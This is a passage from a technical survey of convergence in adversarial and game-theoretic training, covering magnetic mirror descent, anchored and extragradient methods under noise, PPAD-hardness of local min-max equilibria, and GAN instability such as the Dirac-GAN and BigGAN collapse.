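The magnet is the policy at the centre of the penalty, like the reference policy in preference training of language models. If q(a) is the expected payoff of option a, π(a) its current probability and ρ(a) its probability under the magnet, the new probability is proportional to

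[π(a) · ρ(a)^(ch) · e^(h·q(a))]^(1/(1 + ch))

With c = 0, this is multiplicative weights. For positive c, Sokota and colleagues proved that if h is at most c/L², the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + hc per step. In a matrix game, L is the largest absolute payoff. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and c = h = 0.1, the bound guarantees a tenfold fall in the divergence in about 230 steps.

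The error caused by the penalty is bounded. At the penalised equilibrium, a player can gain at most c · ln(1/p) in the original game by switching to an option that has probability p under the magnet. With two equally likely options and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.07. But if the magnet is a language model, a particular long response might have probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound is then 23, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Convergence to the penalised equilibrium is weak evidence that no winning argument exists if the magnet would almost never produce one.

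Sokota and colleagues also tried two variants, one that shrinks the penalty and one that lets the magnet trail behind the current policy. Exploitability fell under both in small games, including two simplified forms of poker. Both did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker whose guarantee covers the average iterate. An improved form of that method did best.

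In two larger games, Sokota and colleagues estimated exploitability by training an opponent for 10 million steps against each frozen policy. Policies trained with magnetic mirror descent were less exploitable after 10 million steps than after 1 million. Those trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did not reliably improve with more training. These estimates are only lower bounds on exploitability, and the convergence theorem does not cover neural networks.

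### Stratego and Generals.io

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained DeepNash to play Stratego, a game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose types are hidden from the opponent. DeepNash used the recentring argument under the name "regularised Nash dynamics". After a fixed number of learning steps, the current policy became the new reference policy. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon games site and took third place in the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs.

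DeepNash solved each penalised game only approximately, so the proof did not guarantee this result. The network also gave every move some probability, which led to occasional blunders. The developers fine-tuned it to drop unlikely moves and filtered out further mistakes during play.

A later Stratego system, Ataraxos, was far cheaper to train, at a few thousand dollars. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both together to damp cycling. This fits the theory, in which a weaker penalty requires smaller steps. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. It also searches for better moves during play, so the penalty alone does not explain the result. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for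 weaknesses in an opponent that did not adapt, so the match was a modest test of exploitability as well as strength.

Superhuman play does not always need such a penalty. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An exponential moving average of the agent's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. This average gives most weight to recent networks, which are probably similar enough to average safely, unlike networks from distant stages of training. The wins against people do not establish that the agent's policy is close to equilibrium, since a specially trained opponent might still exploit it.

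### Anchoring

Anchoring adds a pull towards a fixed point, usually the starting parameters, to each update. With z for both players' parameters, z₀ for their starting values and F for the combined gradient vector, the update is

new z = z − h · F(z) + β · (z₀ − z)

Sohrabi and colleagues show that the anchored update is an ordinary gradient step in a game with an added penalty centred on z₀, of strength β/h. They compare this penalty to weight decay, which penalises large network weights. Constant weight decay would shift the solution permanently, whereas an anchor that fades fast enough relative to the step size leaves no error in the limit.

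In *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026) proved convergence for smooth convex-concave games with the schedule

h = 1/(L√(t + γ)) and β = γ/(t + γ), for any γ ≥ 2

The squared gradient norm at the last iterate is at most a constant divided by the number of steps. Earlier work on anchored gradient descent-ascent had proved only slower rates. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof and wrote it in the proof-checking language Lean.

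The implied penalty strength, β/h, is γL/√(t + γ), so it shrinks in proportion to the step size. On xy with γ = 2, players who start at distance 1 from equilibrium are about 0.02 away after 10,000 steps, compared with about 71 away with the same step sizes and no anchor.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the result to games with constraints, such as those in which players choose probabilities. With γ = 2, L = 1 and a starting distance of 1, their bound guarantees a gradient norm of 0.1 (excluding the part that the constraints block) only after about 5 million steps, although about 400 steps are enough on xy.

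Combining an anchor with extragradient gives a faster guarantee. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, added a pull of strength 1/(k + 2) at step k to both the trial step and the real one. If D is the starting distance from equilibrium, one version of their method guarantees a squared gradient norm of at most

27L²D² / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

For L = D = 1, this guarantees a gradient norm of at most 0.1 after 51 steps, each using two gradients. Yoon and Ryu also proved that no deterministic method that builds its steps from past gradients can improve on the 1/k² rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Extragradient and anchoring each guarantee only 1/k when used alone. Extragradient with a fading anchor can converge faster because its update changes at every step.

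### How noise defeats extragradient

The guarantees above assume exact gradients. In reinforcement learning on language models, the gradients are very noisy, because trainers estimate each one from a limited sample of responses and often give a long response only a single reward.

Even a little noise stops extragradient from reaching the equilibrium of xy. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, added random errors with variance σ² to one player's gradient. If M is the mean squared distance from equilibrium, each step gives

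new M = (1 − h² + h⁴)M + (h² + h⁴)σ²

The inward pull and the added noise are both proportional to h² when h is small, so shrinking the step weakens them equally. If M starts above σ², no step size schedule can bring it below σ². By contrast, when a single model is near the minimum of a curved loss, its inward pull is proportional to h and the noise to h², so smaller steps bring it closer to the minimum.

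Hsieh and colleagues fixed the method by making the trial step larger than the update. With a trial step of size s and an update of size h, the inward pull is roughly 2hs, while the added noise is still roughly h². If both sizes are 0.1, M settles at about 1.02σ². Reducing only the update size to 0.01 lowers this to about 0.05σ². With schedules that shrink the update faster than the trial step, they proved that the last iterate converges in all smooth convex-concave games. In bilinear games, the squared distance can fall in proportion to 1/t. The speed still depends on the game, and in a ten-dimensional test by Sohrabi and colleagues the method stalled with a gradient norm of around 0.1.

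Noise from sampling data can make extragradient diverge. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a game made of separate copies of xy, one for each data point. Extragradient draws one batch of data for the trial step and another for the update. If a data point is only in the second batch, its copy of the game is updated without a trial step. That update is an ordinary gradient step, which moves away from the equilibrium. When each batch contains at most half the data, these outward steps outweigh the inward ones, and the mean squared distance from the equilibrium grows geometrically at any step size. With the full dataset in every batch, extragradient converges if the steps are small enough.

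### Larger batches and variance reduction

In Chavdarova and colleagues' example, training converges if the steps are small and each batch contains more than half the data. More general guarantees require batches that keep growing, so the computation per step increases without limit.

Variance reduction avoids this by occasionally computing the full gradient at a snapshot of the parameters. Between snapshots, the trainer measures how much the gradient on a small sample has changed since the snapshot and adds that change to the stored full gradient. The noise fades as the players and the snapshot approach equilibrium. Chavdarova and colleagues proved that extragradient with this correction converges when each player's loss has enough curvature of its own. In their experiments, it was the only method that converged on the divergent example.

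The correction requires a full gradient over a fixed, finite dataset, which reinforcement learning lacks because the players' own outputs supply the data. Sohrabi and colleagues also cite evidence that variance reduction has limited benefits for deep networks.

### Guarantees with one noisy sample at a time

Two papers from 2026 prove last-iterate convergence without growing batches or variance reduction. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Zheng, Li and So, 2026) adds a small quadratic penalty for each player and then uses noisy extragradient or optimistic steps. Over T steps, the penalty causes an error proportional to its strength c, and the noise leaves an error proportional to 1/(c√T). Setting c = T^(−1/4) balances the two, so the total error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). Reducing it tenfold can therefore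 take 10,000 times as many steps. If the trainer does not know T in advance, the guaranteed rate is T^(−1/5). The previous best rate under comparable assumptions was about T^(−1/7).

Sohrabi and colleagues use an anchor and no look-ahead. At step k, the players move a fraction 1/(k + 2) of the way back to their starting point, measure one noisy gradient at the new point and apply it. The step size is proportional to (k + 2)^(−3/4). The typical gradient norm falls in proportion to k^(−1/4), even if the noise grows with the gradient. The best possible rate is about k^(−1/2), which other methods reach using variance reduction or growing batches.

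On a noisy version of xy, this anchored method's gradient norm after 1,000 gradient evaluations was nearly ten times smaller than any competitor's. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker, requiring about 25 billion steps for a mean squared gradient norm of 0.01 when all its problem constants are 1. The theorem also assumes a convex-concave objective, as do Zheng and colleagues' results.

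## Hardness and impossibility proofs when the objective has no convex structure

Nearly all convergence theorems for extragradient, optimistic and anchored methods require a convex-concave objective, which games between neural networks rarely have. Without that structure, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, and even a weaker, local equilibrium can be infeasible to find. However, these are worst-case results, and gradient methods provably succeed in some games that are not convex-concave in the weights.

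### Games with no Nash equilibrium

Let f(x, y) = (x − y)², where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The x player minimises f by matching y, while the y player maximises it by moving to the end of the range farther from x. The x player can gain whenever x and y differ, and the y player can gain whenever they are equal, so no pair of values is a Nash equilibrium. The sum of the two players' possible gains, called the exploitability, is max(x, 1 − x)², which is never below ¼.

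Unless the players start at the same value, gradient descent-ascent moves both in the same direction at the same speed until y reaches one end of the range, and x then catches up. Training stops at (0, 0) or (1, 1), where both gradients are zero and exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

The game does have an equilibrium if y can randomise: x plays ½, and y plays 0 or 1 with equal probability.

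Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that the same problem can arise in GANs when the generator cannot reproduce the data. In their example, the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1. The generator can shift standard normal noise but cannot stretch it, so its samples are always less spread out than the data. One version uses a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives each sample a score that changes only gradually as the sample changes. In one dimension, the generator's best imitation is centred on zero, like the data. The best discriminator against it scores samples by their distance from zero, because the real data are more spread out. The generator could then raise its score by shifting all its samples to one side, so this pair is not an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that no other pair is one either, and that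 the original GAN has the same problem in this setting.

An equilibrium exists if the generator can match the data exactly. But with a finite training set, that means reproducing the training examples, which developers don't want. An equilibrium can also exist without an exact match. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that Wasserstein GANs have one when the generator's samples are too spread out rather than too narrow.

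Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested three GAN designs on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases the generator's loss fell quickly, so the trained pair had not been at an equilibrium. The pictures also lost all their quality, so the equilibrium may be the wrong target for image generation. They proposed a solution in which the generator moves first, in the spirit of a Stackelberg equilibrium. Failure to reach an equilibrium matters more for debate, where the argument for honesty is about equilibria.

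### A weaker target that always exists

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a game whose objective has no convex structure has an approximate equilibrium. No efficient method is known for any NP-hard problem, and such a method would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The paper therefore studied a local equilibrium with two parameters. A pair (x, y) is an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ.

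The difficulty of finding such a point depends on δ and on how smooth f is. Let G be the fastest rate at which f changes with distance, L the fastest rate at which its gradient changes, and B the largest absolute value of f. The table compares this problem with ordinary minimisation over a bounded region.

| Largest move considered, δ | Approximate local minimum | Approximate local min-max equilibrium |
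|---|---|---|
| Below ε/G | Every point qualifies | Every point qualifies |
| Up to √(2ε/L) | Gradient descent finds one in a number of steps proportional to BL/ε | One always exists, but finding it can be hard |
| The whole region | One always exists, but finding it is NP-hard | One may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard |

For f = (x − y)², G is about 2.83 and L is 4. With ε = 0.01, every point is a local equilibrium if δ is below about 0.0035, and at least one is guaranteed to exist if δ is below about 0.071. The end point (1, 1) is a local equilibrium for any δ below 0.071, because y gains at most 0.005 from such a small move. But y would gain 1 by moving to the other end, so a local equilibrium can be highly exploitable.

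Daskalakis and colleagues used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that approximate local equilibria exist. The theorem states that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point that the map sends to itself. A step of gradient descent-ascent, adjusted to stay inside the region, is such a map, and its fixed points are the approximate local equilibria, up to suitable changes in accuracy. Finding an equilibrium is therefore the same problem as finding a point that gradient descent-ascent would not move, whether or not training would ever reach it.

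### What PPAD-hardness means

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding one in general. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The standard example is a huge network of points and arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. A short program computes any point's neighbours. One known point has an arrow going out but none coming in, so a line starts there. The line cannot loop back on itself, because its start has no incoming arrow and no other point has more than one. It must therefore end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or an end of any other line. If each point's label has 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ points, and following the line could take almost that many steps.

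PPAD contains every search problem that can be efficiently translated into the End-of-the-Line problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game is PPAD-complete.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max equilibrium is PPAD-complete when δ is between √(ε/L) and √(2ε/L). This holds even if 1/ε, G and L grow only polynomially with the dimension d. So no algorithm can efficiently find such an equilibrium in all these games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

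They also proved a lower bound that does not depend on any such assumption. It applies to algorithms that use f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, as gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and anchored methods do. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with at least one of 1/ε, G, L and d. By contrast, the number of steps gradient descent needs to find a local minimum does not depend directly on d and grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

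Minimisation is easier because the loss measures progress. If every step lowers the loss by at least some fixed amount, a bounded loss limits the number of steps. In a min-max game, the values of f need not show how far the players have moved along their path. One player or the other can gain at every step while the path winds through a large part of the space or forms a loop.

### From coupled constraints to a hypercube

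The 2020 proof is limited by its use of coupled constraints, in which one player's choice restricts what the other may choose. In adversarial training, the generator's weights do not restrict the discriminator's, so it was unclear whether the result applied to more natural games.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof that makes the role of these constraints clear. Let F be a rule that assigns a direction to each point, and consider

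f(x, y) = (x − y) · F(x)

with a constraint that keeps x and y close together. The y player's gradient is −F(x), so it moves in that direction. The x player's gradient is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which the constraint keeps small. Since x moves against its gradient, it also moves approximately along −F(x).

The two players therefore move together along the vector field F. Gradient descent on a single loss can only move downhill, but F can also circulate. Finding a point where the players would come to rest is PPAD-hard even when F(x) = Dx + c, for a matrix D and vector c. The objective is then only quadratic in x and linear in y, and the problem stays hard even if the required accuracy ε does not shrink as the dimension grows.

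Bernasconi and colleagues also considered players with different constraints. If y must copy x while x can move freely, the problem is PPAD-hard even with a bilinear objective. Bilinear games are easy to solve when each player has its own fixed set of choices, so the difficulty here comes entirely from the constraints.

Symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and swapping their strategies swaps their payoffs, can be hard for a similar reason. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding a local equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic objectives. Requiring the strategies to match has much the same effect as a coupled constraint. This case resembles self-play, where one set of weights plays both sides. Finding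 an equilibrium in which the strategies differ is harder still, because one may not exist. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that this version is as hard as finding solutions to NP problems.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed the main gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, which proved PPAD-hardness when each player chooses freely from its own fixed set. The result holds even on the hypercube, where each coordinate of x and y only has to lie between 0 and 1. As before, 1/ε, G, L and B need only grow polynomially with the dimension.

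Earlier hardness proofs for equilibria often made one player imitate the other. That is difficult in a zero-sum game without coupled constraints, because if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built an objective that represents a logic circuit. Each player has a group of variables for each wire, and the wire's value is 1 if the two groups are far apart and 0 if they are close. The players' incentives are meant to make each gate's output correct.

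Later gates also influence the players' choices at earlier ones, which could make the calculation wrong. The construction therefore includes many copies of each variable, each with a different correction for this influence, so that some copies cancel almost all of it. If a gate still fails, x and y must be close together in some copy, and that copy gives a solution to the hard problem from the 2024 proof. Any local equilibrium thus gives a solution to either the circuit problem or the earlier problem, and both are PPAD-hard.

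A hypercube is a much better model of training than coupled constraints. Some Wasserstein GANs, for example, clip every discriminator weight to a fixed range. But most networks have no hard limits on their weights, and limits matter for these proofs. Daskalakis and colleagues note that if weights can take any value and f is bounded, it is easy to find a point where the whole gradient is close to zero by having both players descend f. For small enough δ, that point counts as an approximate local equilibrium, even though y has been minimising the objective it should maximise. A larger δ could rule out such useless solutions, but a solution would no longer be guaranteed to exist.

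### Attractors that contain no stationary point

The hardness proofs concern how long it takes to find a solution, while other results describe where particular algorithms end up if they run forever. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) covers gradient descent-ascent, extragradient, the optimistic method and the proximal point method, as well as alternating updates and schemes that update one player several times for each update of the other.

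If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, all these methods provably end up following the continuous gradient flow, even with noisy gradients. An attractor of the flow is a set, possibly a cycle, that draws in all nearby paths. If the flow has an attractor, the methods converge to it with high probability when they start close enough and take small enough steps.

This helps to explain why success on f = xy may not carry over to other games. The flow on xy circles at whatever distance it starts, so no circle attracts its neighbours, and the small differences between methods decide whether they move inward or outward. A tiny change to the objective can create a cycle that attracts all the methods. Hsieh and colleagues give the example

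f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

where ε is now a small positive number that sets the strength of the added term. Under gradient flow, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The outward and inward effects therefore balance when r² = 4/3. Players inside this circle drift outward and players outside it drift inward, so they end up close to a cycle of radius 1.15. The only stationary point is the origin, which repels them.

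Extragradient can avoid this cycle if its step size stays large enough. With ε = 0.01, it converges to the origin at a constant step size of 0.1 but cycles at 0.001. The origin is a stationary point but not a Nash equilibrium, because y can gain by moving away from it, so a method that cycles here has not missed an available Nash equilibrium.

A second example, with a more complicated polynomial, has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.4). An unstable cycle surrounds the point and pushes away players who approach from outside, so the methods are unlikely to reach it from most starting points. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point as desirable, but the second derivatives show that y could gain from a small change, so it is a local solution only if y moves first.

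In further experiments on these two games, second-order methods and Adam, an optimiser many GAN developers use, also failed. The averages of the parameters over the run did settle, but at points that were not stationary. Hsieh and colleagues do not claim that such cycles are the main reason GAN training fails, and they leave open whether the cycles occur in large networks.

### Games with hidden convex-concave structure

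All these negative results rely on specially built objectives. In many practical games, the competition is simple and only the networks are complicated. Suppose the players' weights are θ and φ, their networks produce outputs F(θ) and G(φ), and the objective is

L(F(θ), G(φ))

where L now stands for a function that is convex-concave in the outputs. This is a hidden convex-concave game. Matching pennies becomes one if each player sets its probability of heads through a network.

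Hidden structure does not guarantee convergence. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied the bilinear case. When each player has two options and the equilibrium uses both, gradient flow is periodic from any suitable starting point. For games with more options, they proved that gradient flow is recurrent when a sigmoid function turns a separate weight into each output probability. Finite steps never reduce the quantity that gradient flow preserves, so they do not bring the players to equilibrium either. In the two-option game, the time-averaged probabilities do converge to equilibrium.

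Training can also stop at a false equilibrium because of the network. Suppose a player's probability of heads rises to a peak of 0.4 as one weight increases, then falls, and reaches 0.5 only at much larger weights. A player who starts to the left of the peak cannot cross it under gradient flow, because the gradient vanishes there, and so never reaches the equilibrium probability of 0.5. Flokas and colleagues constructed games in which this happens from a set of starting points with positive probability, and showed that gradient descent with finite steps can fail in the same way.

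Two years later, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021) proved a positive result in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*. They called a starting point "safe" if no such obstacle separates either player from the equilibrium. If L is strictly convex in one player's outputs or strictly concave in the other's, gradient flow from a safe starting point converges to an equilibrium of the hidden game. This is stronger than convergence to a local equilibrium, because at an equilibrium of the hidden game neither player could gain from any change in its outputs, however large.

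One of their examples is a small GAN in which the generator learns the standard deviation α of a normal distribution whose true standard deviation is s. With a discriminator weight v, the objective is

(s² − α²)v − v²/2

The objective is concave in α when v is positive, but the generator minimises over α, so the game is not convex-concave in the weights. It becomes convex-concave if we treat α² as the generator's output. Gradient flow from any positive α converges to α = s and v = 0, but it cycles without the penalty v²/2.

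Adding a penalty on both players' outputs extends the result to any hidden convex-concave game, with the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy. The result also requires each output to have its own set of weights, which is a more serious restriction because changing one weight in an ordinary neural network usually affects many outputs.

### Wide networks

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* removes this restriction for networks with one hidden layer. It proves that alternating gradient descent-ascent converges to a Nash equilibrium with high probability, and that the error shrinks geometrically.

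The proof uses the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a player's gradient can be small only if the player is close to its best response. This rules out false equilibria. A hidden game satisfies the condition if each player's objective is strongly convex or strongly concave in that player's outputs, and the player's weights can move those outputs in every direction. Wide, randomly initialized networks have this second property with high probability. The proof then shows that the weights travel such a short distance during training that the networks never lose the property.

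The theorem has several conditions:

- The starting weights come from a normal distribution with small enough variance.
- The activation function is smooth, and the training inputs are sufficiently varied.
- Each player has its own strongly convex loss term, and the interaction between the players' outputs is bilinear.
- An equilibrium exists in the networks' weights.
- For n training examples, each hidden layer has at least about n³ units divided by the input dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms.

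With 1,000 examples and 100 input dimensions, the last condition requires about 10 million hidden units per network. Comparable results for training a single network need a width that grows only linearly with n. The paper acknowledges that practical networks are usually deep and that developers often give one player several updates per round instead of simply alternating.

### How closely language models fit these conditions

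Language-model games have some hidden structure. If two models each write one response to the same prompt, the expected reward is bilinear in the probabilities they assign to whole responses. A penalty for departing from a reference policy makes this hidden game strictly convex-concave, as the 2021 theorem requires. But the theorem also requires each output to have its own weights, and a language model uses the same weights for every response.

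The theorem for wide networks allows shared weights, but its proof requires that the weights can move all the outputs independently. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, far more than any model has weights, so it cannot adjust all their probabilities independently. Treating individual tokens as the outputs would avoid such large numbers, but the expected reward is not generally convex-concave in token probabilities. Language models also start from pretrained weights instead of random ones, have many layers, and learn from noisy gradients.

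The hardness proofs are no closer to practice, because their objectives encode circuits or carefully chosen direction fields, and the proofs give no reason to expect such structures in a game between language models. Pretraining may also start both players near a good solution. Still, unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no theorem can guarantee that training efficiently finds even a local equilibrium in every smooth game on a hypercube. A claim like the one in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, therefore needs evidence about the particular game and models.

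## Experiments with generative adversarial networks

GANs are the longest-running experiment in adversarial gradient training. Since 2014, researchers have run into every kind of failure described so far and tried most of the remedies that theory suggests. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have since replaced GANs for most image generation. GAN results from before 2025 are therefore mainly of historical interest, but they are still the largest body of evidence on how two neural networks behave when trained against each other.

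### Where the 2014 proof departs from practice

Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence in two steps. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data and p_G are the probability densities of real and generated data. Substituting this into the objective leaves the generator with a loss of −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. This loss is convex in p_G, so small steps on p_G lead to the data distribution. The proof avoids cycles because a discriminator that always best-responds leaves only one loss to descend.

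In practice, the generator's loss is not convex in the network weights that each step updates. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed to the good performance of neural networks elsewhere. The discriminator also never reaches its optimum, because training it fully before each generator step would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset.

### Mode-hopping on a ring of clusters

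In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle, a toy example that Barnett reproduces. The generator kept moving from cluster to cluster and never covered all eight at once. A recurrent network that they trained to draw handwritten digits also cycled, in its case through digit-like blobs.

Each generator step partly collapses the generator's outputs towards the one that the current discriminator scores highest, so this target moves whenever the discriminator changes.

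Metz and colleagues' remedy, unrolling, makes the generator's gradient account for the discriminator's reaction. Before each generator step, the trainer simulates K discriminator steps and differentiates through the simulation. On the game xy, with a discriminator learning rate of η, the simulated steps change y to y + Kηx. The generator then minimises

x(y + Kηx) = xy + Kηx²

The extra term pulls x towards zero, so small steps spiral inward. With ten simulated steps, the generator soon covered the whole ring and continued to cover it.

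Metz and colleagues also used a harder test, StackedMNIST, in which each image combines three handwritten digits. A separate classifier counts how many of the 1,000 possible combinations the generator produces. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ten steps of unrolling raised the average count from 31 to 327. With a half-size discriminator, ten steps raised it from 628 to 817, but a single step lowered it to 524. Results varied widely between runs. Every generator update requires backpropagation through all the simulated steps.

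### Vanishing gradients

Training the discriminator longer might reduce mode-hopping if a lagging discriminator causes it, but it can also shrink the generator's gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) tested this effect in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. According to *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. In one of the three cases, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

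The gradient vanishes because real and generated images each occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. These surfaces barely overlap, so a good discriminator can separate them almost perfectly. Under the original loss, log(1 − D), the generator's gradient is proportional to D, the discriminator's estimated probability that the generated image is real, so the generator learns almost nothing when D is 0.001. Under the alternative that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, −log D, the factor is 1 − D, which is 0.999 for the same image. But Arjovsky and Bottou proved that as the discriminator approaches its optimum, the generator's gradients either vanish or become very unstable, depending on the loss. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) likewise reports that the alternative loss makes training oscillate more.

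Vanishing gradients are caused by the loss and would occur even if the discriminator best-responded at every step, as the 2014 proof requires. When the generator hops between modes on the ring, it does receive useful gradients, but the dynamics of the two players reacting to each other keep it from settling.

### Late collapse in BigGAN

Developers usually judge image generators by two scores. The Inception Score is high when a trained classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a classifier's internal features for real and generated images, and a lower FID is better.

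In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a large GAN called BigGAN on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Larger batches and wider networks gave much better images but made training less stable. With batches of 512 or 1,024 images, training lasted a million steps. With 2,048, it collapsed after about 732,000 steps, and with a wider network, after about 295,000. With further changes that sped up learning, it collapsed after between 150,000 and 185,000 steps.

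Brock and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in each network. Some of the generator's weight matrices grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse, but limiting their growth did not prevent it. A strong penalty on the discriminator's gradient prevented the collapse but lowered the Inception Score by 45%. The weakest penalty that worked still lowered the score by 20%. Brock and colleagues got better images by letting the collapse happen and using parameters saved before it.

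The discriminator had also memorised its training images. It classified more than 98% of them correctly, but did no better than chance on new ones. Memorisation cannot fully explain the instability, because it also occurred in the runs that regularisation had stabilised. More data may help, since BigGAN stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on a dataset of 292 million images.

### The Dirac-GAN

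Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reproduced GAN oscillation with only two parameters. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point is 0 and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, with higher scores for points it considers generated. Apart from a constant, the objective is

f(ψθ), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

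The generator minimises this and the discriminator maximises it. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0.

The slope of f at zero is ½, so near the equilibrium θ changes at the rate −ψ/2 and ψ at the rate θ/2. The eigenvalues are ±i/2, so the players circle the equilibrium as they do in the game xy, but at half the speed. Simultaneous updates spiral outward at any learning rate. Alternating updates cycled in Mescheder and colleagues' experiments. Giving the discriminator several updates per generator update does not make the eigenvalues more favourable to convergence.

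When θ is positive, the discriminator increases ψ, which pushes the generator towards 0. ψ is largest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. At θ = 0, the score is zero for every ψ, so flattening the slope would not improve the discriminator's objective.

Training can also fail to converge on real images, because they occupy a thin surface within the space of possible images. The discriminator's output can change steeply in directions leading off that surface without the discriminator misjudging any real image. The resulting gradient pushes a generator that already matches the data off the surface. Earlier work had proved local convergence, under further assumptions, for data that fill the space.

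Mescheder and colleagues' remedy is a zero-centred gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator for the squared slope of its score. The R1 penalty measures the slope at real data points and R2 at generated ones. On the Dirac-GAN, both equal (γ/2)ψ², where γ is the penalty's strength. The rate of change of ψ becomes θ/2 − γψ, and the eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1)

Any positive γ gives them negative real parts:

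| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium with very small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | cycles |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | spirals inward slowly |
| 1 | −0.5 and −0.5 | approaches without rotating |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | ψ flattens almost at once, then θ moves very slowly |

This penalty does not move the equilibrium, unlike the penalties that pull players towards an arbitrary centre. The discriminator is flat at the equilibrium, so the penalty is zero there. This works only because the designers know about that flatness in advance, and only if the generator can match the data. BigGAN could not match ImageNet exactly, which may be one reason the penalty lowered its score.

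For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that the R1 or R2 penalty makes training converge from starting points near the equilibrium. They assumed, along with some technical conditions, that the generator can reproduce the data and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. In their image experiments, GANs without a penalty soon suffered mode collapse, while R1 allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution. On small two-dimensional problems, the penalties were only slightly better than no penalty.

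*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) suggests that a zero-centred penalty also helps by encouraging the discriminator to spread its gradient more evenly. With the original loss, the discriminator concentrates on regions where generated and real samples are close together, which leaves the generator no gradient towards the rest of the data.

### Other remedies compared

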